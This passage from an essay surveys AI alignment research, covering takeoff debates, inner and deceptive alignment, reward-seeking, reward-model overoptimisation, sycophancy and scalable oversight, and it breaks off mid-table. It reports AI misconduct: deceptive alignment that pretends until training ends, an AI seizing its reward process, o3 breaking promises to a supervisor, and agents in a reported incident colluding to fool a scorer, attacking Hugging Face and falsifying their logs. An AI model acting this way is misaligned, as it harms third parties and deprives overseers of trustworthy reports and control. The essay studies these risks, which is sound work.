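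Smooth loss curves are only weak evidence for Christiano's view, because an ability can jump while loss falls smoothly, as GPT-3's arithmetic did. The record since then is better evidence, and *What just happened?* judges that it has vindicated him against Yudkowsky's original prediction. That seems right for the approach to human-level AI, but it doesn't settle what comes after. World output has not yet doubled within four years, and AI might automate its own development before it has much effect on the economy. The same essay reports that Tom Davidson, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research and Christiano himself now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software very fast without waiting for more computers, though its author doesn't expect one. If one happened and world output then doubled in one year without first doubling over four,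 Christiano's 2018 prediction would fail by its own definition.

Christiano also described a disaster that doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities. *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) starts from the fact that machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to make people feel informed than to inform them. As companies and governments hand over more decisions, the measurements keep improving while the things they were meant to track get worse, and people slowly lose the ability to notice or change course. The other half of the essay is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Training may also produce systems that seek influence because doing so scores well, and a crisis could make many of them fail at once.

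### Goals that nobody wrote down

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguished two questions that the older picture had combined. The first is whether the training objective captures what people want. The second, which they named the inner alignment problem, is whether the trained system pursues that objective at all. Their example of a failure is natural selection, which favoured whatever spread genes but produced people who use contraception.

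In 2022, Lauro Langosco and co-workers trained an agent by rewarding it for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right and ignored it. Nobody can yet reliably predict which goal an agent will pursue in a new setting. Brown and Young looked for a theory in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by training agents on more than 100 different training sequences and testing them in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

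Hubinger and colleagues worried more about what they called deceptive alignment, which is harder to catch than an agent that runs the wrong way. It requires a model that has a goal reaching beyond the current round of training, understands that training could change this goal, and expects training to end. For example, trainers might reward leaving a maze by exit A when the model has come to prefer exit B. If the model heads for B now, it reaches B once, and training then removes the preference. If it goes to A for the remaining 100 training rounds, it can go to B in all 10,000 uses that follow. So a model with the wrong goal has a reason to behave perfectly until training ends. This argument involves pretence, as the older story did, but it doesn't require a written goal or a sudden jump. In 2019, there was no example of it happening.

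Ajeya Cotra applied the idea to the way companies were starting to train models. Her essay *Without Specific Countermeasures* (2022) follows a fictional company, Magma, that trains a model named Alex on a wide range of computer work while people rate the results. The raters are sometimes wrong. They reward a flattering report, or they miss an error that Alex has covered up. Alex therefore scores higher by working out what raters will approve of than by being honest, even if the two usually coincide. Cotra called this playing the training game. (Sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a mild form of it.)

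Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on research, which soon moves too fast for people to follow, and at some point they can no longer correct it. If Alex wants reward, the safest way to get it is to take control of the process that gives it. If Alex wants something else and was only pretending to cooperate, it no longer has a reason to pretend. The essay's title states its main condition. Cotra assumed that Magma was in a race and took only the obvious precautions, and she did not argue that better ones would fail.

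Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann made a similar case to machine-learning researchers in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They described three ways a model could learn the wrong goal. The reward may be wrong in a consistent way, the model may fixate on the feedback itself, or a goal may merely correlate with reward during training, as reaching the right-hand end of the level did in the coin example.

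These arguments assume a model that knows a good deal about people and about its own training. This was a bold assumption in 2015, but GPT-3 made it ordinary, because a language model gets its knowledge from text before anyone trains it for particular tasks.

The pseudonymous writer janus drew a different conclusion from the same fact. In *Simulators* (2022), janus argued that a model trained only on prediction has no preference about what happens next. It continues a nurse's diary as a nurse and a swindler's letter as a swindler. The characters can have goals, but the model that produces them needn't, so it is a mistake to ask what GPT-3 wants. The practical question is then which character a developer ends up with and whether it lasts. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives reason to doubt that it will. Developers select a persona when they teach a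 model to follow instructions, but later reinforcement learning may alter it. But the essay also argues that training constrains a model's motives much less than its actions, so developers might be able to preserve good motives even in a model that practises on tasks that reward greed.

### Misuse, and DeepMind's assumptions

Gradual progress makes it important who owns and uses AI models. In the older picture, it hardly mattered who built the first superintelligence because nobody would control it. With gradual progress, models would for some years be strong enough to help a criminal but too weak to take over anything, and a company that rents a model to millions of people will rent it to some who want to do harm. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had dealt only with accidents. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce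 fake news, and over the following years help with cyberattacks or biological weapons became a standard worry. Companies also found misuse convenient to study because they could test for dangerous capabilities directly.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for addressing severe harm, which reflects the newer picture of the dangers. It sorts the risks largely by who has bad intent. In misuse, the user intends harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. "Knowingly" here includes cases where training has taught a model to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good. In a mistake, nobody intends harm, as when an AI overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs repair. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people and systems, and fixing any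 one of them would not prevent the harm. The plan covers only misuse and misalignment.

The plan rests on four background assumptions, each with consequences for research:

| Assumption | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Nothing in current methods stops AI at human level | People will need AI to help them supervise AI |
| Powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Favour safeguards that fit existing training and are quick to adopt |
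| Automated research could accelerate itself | AI may have to take on more of the safety work |
| Ability won't leap far ahead of gradual growth in computing and research effort | Test each generation, and leave far stronger systems for later |

The last of these, continuity, is Christiano's side of the takeoff debate restated in terms of inputs. It doesn't limit the speed of progress, which could become ten times faster and still count as continuous if the computing and research effort behind it had grown in proportion. Shah and colleagues think it very likely that some major problem would catch them unprepared if AI went in a single step from chatbots to systems that made all human work obsolete. They also leave goals that drift over time, and new dangers specific to superintelligence, to future work.

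Within those limits, they don't assume that training succeeds, so their second line of defence is to treat the AI as an untrusted employee, with restricted access and constant monitoring. They advise caution about training a model against its monitor, because the model might learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it. MIRI's theorists had worried about a machine that behaves well only while someone is watching, and here that worry is treated as a security problem for engineers.

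### Did the central problem survive?

Some people think language models removed a large part of the case for doom. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that safety writers had expected it to be very hard to put human values into a form a machine could use, but that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, argues that developers have far more control over a neural network than any parent or employer has over a person, because they can read and adjust every parameter and choose everything the network learns from.

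Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. He said it would know what they meant, and the hard part was to make it care. Earlier accounts of the danger partly support him, because a machine that deceives its makers has to understand them. But some people had held the position Barnett criticized. In 2015, Soares used the goal of filling the universe with diamond to describe how hard it was to specify even a simple goal in terms a machine could use, and language models at least seem to have a concept of diamond.

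In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow an AI rather than design it, so the goals it ends up with need only have coincided with good scores during training. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers can only test an AI that is too weak to defeat them, but what matters is how the first AI strong enough to defeat them behaves. If that is right, gradual progress and pleasant chatbots offer little reassurance.

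The two sides disagree about how well good behaviour now predicts behaviour later, when a model could get away with behaving badly. I doubt either side can settle this from the models people already use, since both expect those to behave fairly well. Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written as evhub (2025). Asked to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what a median human would, he thought it would be close and that he'd probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about future models.

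### Reinforcement learning and the grader

The reinforcement learning that companies have added since 2024 reinforces any behavior that produced a good result, including tricks the developers never thought of. A model that works for hours towards a result is also much more like the agents in the older picture of AI danger than GPT-3 was.

The motive researchers now discuss most is a modest one, reward-seeking. A reward-seeker tries to do whatever it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the usually automatic process that scores its work. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls this a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and takes no extra reasoning. A schemer, by contrast, has a secret ambition and must work out that scoring well now will serve it later.

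The trouble is that a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, written like news articles or textbooks. One copy learned that graders favour a certain style of code and that users or OpenAI's leadership favour the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. Their measure is

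grader gap = rate(grader likes it, the other party doesn't) − rate(the other party likes it, grader doesn't),

where "rate" is how often the model writes in that style. Making the documents more memorable or the style more familiar would affect both copies alike, so a large gap means that the model follows the grader in particular. They put the claims in documents and not in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised a prompt as a test.

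They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew during the run, while the models' preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. They then tested whether the model would keep a promise, which matters more than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if it had learned from the documents that graders reward finished tasks, and 24% if it had learned that graders reward honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

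The 87% was close to the rate before any documents. The late version habitually broke promises but became honest when it learned that honesty was rewarded, which is encouraging mainly for people who control the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, includes a smaller example. A late version answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, in a request that also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers.

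Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on a model that Redwood had deliberately trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a second cheating model, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned the habit less thoroughly. The measure could be too low, because some models detected the test and sided with the user because they expected a grader to like that.

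The o3 result may not hold for other models. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's in too many ways to tell which difference matters. Still, the claim that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward needs to be qualified.

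### Which habits does training spread?

Several groups are looking for those conditions with mathematics borrowed from population genetics. If w is how strongly training reinforces an answer and s is how much of some trait the answer shows, the simplest form of the Price equation gives the change in the average trait:

change in average s = Cov(w, s) / average w

Suppose one answer in ten flatters the user, and training reinforces flattering answers 20% more than the rest. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 and the average reinforcement is 1.02, so after one step the share of flattering answers rises from 10% to about 11.8%. If the advantage lasts, the share exceeds 80% after twenty steps. A trait can spread this way without causing the high scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewarded a toy model according to a hidden quality score, and traits that merely correlated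 with quality spread almost exactly as the equation predicted.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) extends this work from toy settings to practical training. Its equation, with one constant fitted to a single training run, predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. From measurements made before training, the researchers could also predict whether a bad habit, such as needless formatting, would grow or fade, and they changed the rewards accordingly. It is unclear whether the same method can forecast deception, which starts out much rarer and is harder to score.

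*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward. When a model trains on many kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced only when that kind comes up, while reward-seeking can be reinforced on all of them. More varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail over task-specific tricks in the toy model. More variety can also make up for the habit being rarer at the start, and the boundary between the cases where it prevails and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. This scaling law for a motive is so far only theoretical. If it held in practice, it would be a problem for developers, because varied training is the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson from too few examples.

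Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and co-workers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, appeared on December 3, 2026. It offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports that the framework holds across several training set-ups. The framework is meant to replace the verbal arguments about such pressures, which go back to Hubinger and Cotra, with numbers that people on different sides can check.

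### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large test of its models' hacking ability, in which every agent was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to contact one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and worked together to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

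The attack grew out of a minor goal, which was to fool an automated scorer. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They soon found a general way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they set out to learn how it worked and to fool it. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsified passages. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary under the same title that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

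Cotra was another of the investigators, and the incident resembles her 2022 essay in that the agents pursued the score and treated everything else as an obstacle. It also resembles the paperclip story, since a trivial goal led to a search for access and to covering tracks, but the agents showed no larger ambition. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts such reward-seekers with the classic schemer, which aims to control the world. A reward-seeker is easy to satisfy, usually focuses only on its own current task, and tends to misbehave where people can see it.

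The agents were noticeable, but they were less selfish than that description suggests, because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Redwood had anticipated this sort of trouble, warning that a model's modest motives may grow once many copies can talk to each other, since one copy that picks up a larger goal could spread it to the rest. It also expects harm without any revolt. Safety research is hard to check, so a model that does well only where someone checks will produce safety research that looks sound but isn't. A far more capable reward-seeker might still take over if force became the surest way to get its reward.

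In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, a blogger who writes as Sam (2026) says that some people see such incidents as slapdash security, while others see models about to escape their makers' control. Both readings can be true of this incident. The agents could communicate because they shared a service that nobody had designed to keep its users apart, and better isolation might well have prevented the incident. But poor isolation explains only how the agents could cooperate on an attack, not why they chose to. Part of the reason is that the test asked them to hack and gave many of them no honest way to succeed.

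How much reinforcement learning contributed is still unknown. METR investigated what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not what caused them to act and reason that way. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

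## Alignment experiments on language models

Anyone who expected AGI to resemble GPT-3 and to arrive within a couple of decades had good reason to experiment on language models. They could test a safety method on small and large models to see whether it worked better or worse as models grew.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, a company recently founded by Amodei, Kaplan and other former OpenAI staff, argued that it was best to start by aligning the language models that already existed. A researcher who can tackle a problem directly, they wrote, "needs a good excuse for not doing so". Alignment researchers used to have one, because there was no capable general-purpose AI to study, but large language models had removed it. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that far more capable systems might fail in different ways.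 If they and others kept failing to align existing models, they argued, the failures would show where the hardest problems were and give people a reason to be more cautious about scaling.

Alignment experiments on language models began before the scaling papers. Daniel Ziegler and co-workers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on human preferences in September 2019, four months before the first scaling-law paper. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) attribute their interest in how results change with model size to the scaling laws.

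### From summaries to instructions

Ziegler's team had trouble with its human judges, who liked summaries that copied whole sentences and often disagreed with the researchers about quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their judges more carefully and used larger models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The method was the RLHF of the 2017 robot experiments, with pairs of summaries in place of video clips. The language model trained to maximise

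R = r − β log(π_new / π_old).

Here r is the reward model's score (the "reward predictor" of 2017), and the fraction compares the summary's probability under the new model with its probability under the original one. The second term penalises the new model for drifting towards summaries unlike those the reward model was trained on.

In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Longer summaries explained about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. The larger reward model was also biased towards length. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

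*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended training on human feedback from a single task to the wide range of requests made by OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked alternative answers to other prompts. OpenAI then trained the model further on those rankings with RLHF and called the result InstructGPT.

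The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. (*What just happened?* mistakes this for a win over a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on demonstrations, which would have been much more impressive.) When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers and GPT-3 in 41%.

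The small model was better than GPT-3 at following instructions, although it had no more knowledge. GPT-3 often failed to do what people asked even when it was capable of it. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while the large InstructGPT wrote the story. But InstructGPT also accepted nonsensical premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state.

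Training the large InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. They also thought that testing on real products gave alignment researchers feedback they had lacked, but acknowledged that this approach doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

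ChatGPT used much the same training method as InstructGPT, and human preferences still helped to shape the chatbots of 2025 and 2026. InstructGPT usually obeyed harmful requests, and when told to be offensive it was more toxic than GPT-3, so developers later trained models to refuse. They also added the reinforcement learning on checkable problems described earlier. The 2022 results show that a modest amount of feedback can make a model act as a particular group of people would like. However, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the experiment could not show whether a model would behave the same way if it had something to gain from misbehaving.

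### The cost of alignment at different sizes

If alignment training makes a model less capable, developers will be tempted to skip it. Researchers call this loss of capability an alignment tax. InstructGPT at first scored below GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning.

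Askell and colleagues studied how the alignment tax varies with size, using models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They used a very simple alignment method, placing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's question, and the model continued in the same style. On programming problems, the prompt made small models noticeably worse, apparently because its length interfered with their answers, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did slightly better with it. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size.

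The prompt's benefits also depended on model size. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt but less with it, even though none of its 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing to do harm. The prompt also seems to have reversed the trend on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where larger models had tended to do worse.

Bai and colleagues found the same pattern with RLHF, which changes a model much more than a prompt does. They had people talk to models and pick the more helpful of two replies, or, in separate sessions, try to provoke harmful replies and pick the worse one. Training on these choices lowered small models' average scores on standard tests. At 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, it raised scores on questions asked without examples and left scores on questions asked with examples about the same. A team that could afford only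 small models would therefore have concluded that RLHF makes models less capable. Bai and colleagues make this point themselves, and it became one of the arguments for safety researchers to work with very large models.

They also found that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. A reward model that had learned only one did much worse than chance at judging the other, since the safest reply is often a refusal. Larger reward models learned both more easily.

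The alignment tax has largely stayed low, in that companies routinely release models after alignment training and customers prefer them. But researchers measured this tax with ability tests, on models trained to be polite and refuse some requests. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might have a higher tax. Safeguards such as restricted access and constant monitoring can also slow an AI down without reducing its abilities.

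### Optimising an imperfect reward

A reward model only approximates the preferences of the people it learned from. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they optimised summaries against an early reward model. As they optimised harder, people at first liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually preferred the summaries with lower scores.

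In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derived scaling laws for what happens when a language model is optimised too hard against a learned reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against the proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

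They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. They measured how far each method had moved the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π_new / π_old) over the new model's answers. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 6. These formulas fit the gold score, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The last three rows follow by algebra.

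| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / 4β | β × distance at the peak |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | about 7.4 times that at the peak |

α describes how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls it back. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.25, when the proxy chooses from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 lowers it to 1.16, even though the proxy's own score goes on rising. Someone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

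Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so a developer could optimise further against them before the gold score fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not change the amount of overoptimisation, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A KL penalty like the one in the summarisation work had only the effect of stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial model.

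Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to optimisation reaching answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, and the proxy goes on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. If the proxy were just the true reward plus random noise, with both normally distributed, the true reward would keep rising. Picking high proxy scores would select partly for luck, but a fraction of the apparent gain, Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)), would be real, and that fraction is always positive.

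This suggests collecting new comparisons as the model changes. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the formula predicts a gold score higher by βd log k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Bai and colleagues had already been retraining on new feedback about once a week, and people preferred the resulting models.

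Developers now often skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimise too, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits their results well. A simple quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, fits about equally well, so the rise-and-fall pattern is better established than the exact equation.

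Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much good a given amount of preference data can do. They treat answers as random draws from a bell curve. The best of n draws is on average about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so even a perfect judge gets slowly diminishing returns from more choice. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the possible gain grows roughly as

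√(min(log M, K)).

The smaller quantity sets the limit, so a developer should let the model drift further only as fast as log M grows. Raising M from 600 to 300,000, the range tested, increases √(log M) by only 40%. The measured gains closely followed √(log M), but for the smallest reward models log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. These experiments didn't use human judges either.

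This research still partly applied in 2026. Answers that a program can check don't need a learned reward model, but the program is still a proxy for what the developer wants. Gao and colleagues did not cover cases where the model deliberately manipulates its judge, because their models were too weak to attempt it. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did try to fool their scorer, which is behavior that no formula in d describes.

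### Sycophancy

Researchers hoped that trends across model sizes would help them predict how the next model would behave, but some behaviours got worse as models grew. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and co-workers at Anthropic had language models write 154 sets of test questions about the models' own behaviour, which was far faster than having people write them. In one test, an invented user describes their background and views and then asks a question. Larger models more often gave the answer that such a user would like. Models with 52 billion parameters did so more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about language research. RLHF did little to stop this. More RLHF made models more likely to say that they wanted to avoid being shut down, though saying so in a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of what a model would do.

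The link with size was less general than it first looked. In 2023 nostalgebraist ran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models, which had learned only to predict text, and found no sycophancy at any size. However, Google's *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that sycophancy increased with scale, and that an 8-billion-parameter model repeated the user's opinion 26% more often after instruction training. The model correctly rejected a plainly wrong sum when the user gave no opinion, but would agree with it if the user thought it was right. Extra training on examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the truth reduced the problem.

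Human feedback is part of the cause of sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Mrinank Sharma and co-workers, who examined Anthropic's preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's beliefs. A reward model learns this preference, and optimisation strengthens it. Ordinary users have encountered sycophancy more directly than any other problem researchers warned about in this period. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users so much that its answers were unreliable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

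### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Perez also helped run a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. Entrants tested their ideas on GPT-3 models, and the organisers then checked them on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of one model family. Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, mostly because the failures had no clear, serious real-world consequences. The organisers sorted the winning tasks by the likely cause of the failure.

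| Likely cause | Winners | Example of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory overrides the instruction | 4 | Told to repeat a sentence exactly, the model corrects its spelling mistake |
| The model imitates a bad pattern in its training text | 1 | Told that P implies Q and that Q is false, it fails to conclude that P is false |
| An easier task gets in the way | 4 | Asked what a beagle is *not*, it answers "dog" |
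| Correct examples mislead | 2 | It calls a terrible bet wise because the gambler happened to win |

People found these tasks easy. In the betting task, the examples in the prompt were all correct, but every good bet in them had won and every bad bet had lost. Small models did not pick up this pattern and answered at random, while larger models followed it and gave wrong answers when a good bet had lost or a bad one had won.

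Many of the trends reversed at larger scale. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and fell on the other four. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models are just capable enough to do the easier task instead of the real one, while large models can ignore the easier task and do the real one. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed the downward trend on the remaining four tasks. GPT-4 later did well on one of those four, which asks what new information would help to answer a question, with no report of a worked example in the prompt.

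A U-shaped curve can still leave the problem unsolved. On several tasks the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest, and on negated questions even the best model performed close to chance. The contest also found a trend that reversed for the worse. When a task hid an instruction in text that the model was only supposed to repeat, some model families got better at ignoring the instruction as they grew larger, then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones.

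Loss follows a smooth curve over many orders of magnitude of scale, but the trend on a particular task can reverse within one, which seriously limits extrapolation from smaller models. Good trends, such as the alignment tax vanishing in larger models, need the same caution as bad ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the question to reasoning time and presents tasks on which models become less accurate the longer they reason.

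### Supervising a stronger model

Human feedback works only when people can tell good answers from bad ones. By about 2018, researchers had three main proposals for training models on tasks where people can't. In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, the next model learns to match the person's answer, and the process repeats. In Geoffrey Irving's debate proposal, two models argue opposite sides and a person judges. In Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling, people use models they have already trained to help evaluate the next one.

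*What just happened?* argues that these ideas soon lost touch with what their inventors built, which was RLHF. It also agrees with Yudkowsky that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in how the copies interact. Ouyang and colleagues saw more continuity, since RLHF is a component of several such proposals and had already helped a model summarise whole books, which a human judge has no time to read. Both descriptions are fair, because RLHF was a necessary first step for some of these plans, but its success is little evidence of whether the later steps would work.

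In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work on this problem, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team was to have 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human researcher and have it do much of the work.

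The team's best-known result came that December, from Collin Burns and co-workers. Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a superhuman AI, so they had a weak model supervise a strong one. The weak model labelled examples, with mistakes, and the strong model trained on those labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

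If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels but would score 90% with correct ones, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A PGR of zero means that the strong model has only learned to match its supervisor, including its mistakes.

The strong models usually beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, encouraging the strong model during training to trust its own confident answers when it disagreed with the labels raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap tested. GPT-4 could perform close to the level of GPT-3.5 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. Results were worse on chess puzzles, where almost nothing was recovered when the supervisor was very weak, and on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where PGR rarely exceeded 20%. Predicting preferences is the closest of the three tasks to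 RLHF as companies practise it, so the 80% figure is a poor summary of the results.

Burns and co-workers pointed out two ways their set-up may be too easy. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing about these tasks, so the weak labels may only have needed to draw out what it had already learned. No such writing will exist for superhuman tasks. A strong model may also learn to imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes, because human mistakes are so common in its training data.

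OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when Sutskever and Leike left the company. The remaining members moved to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised 20%. Leike went on to lead similar work at Anthropic. The team's end is evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but little evidence about whether the team's research plan was sound. Work on using AI for safety research has continued, and Google DeepMind's 2025 plan relies on a version of the idea.

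In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and three co-workers at MIT tried to calculate how far such supervision could reach. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and rate both sides with Elo scores, as in chess. In an ordinary Elo system, a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. In their model, each side's score in a particular game rises in a straight line with its general ability, between a floor where it can't play at all and a ceiling where more ability no longer helps. If the overseer's line is steeper, oversight gets easier as both sides improve.

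They fitted these lines to language models playing four games. With an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability, the overseer's success rate depended heavily on the game:

| Game | Overseer's success rate |
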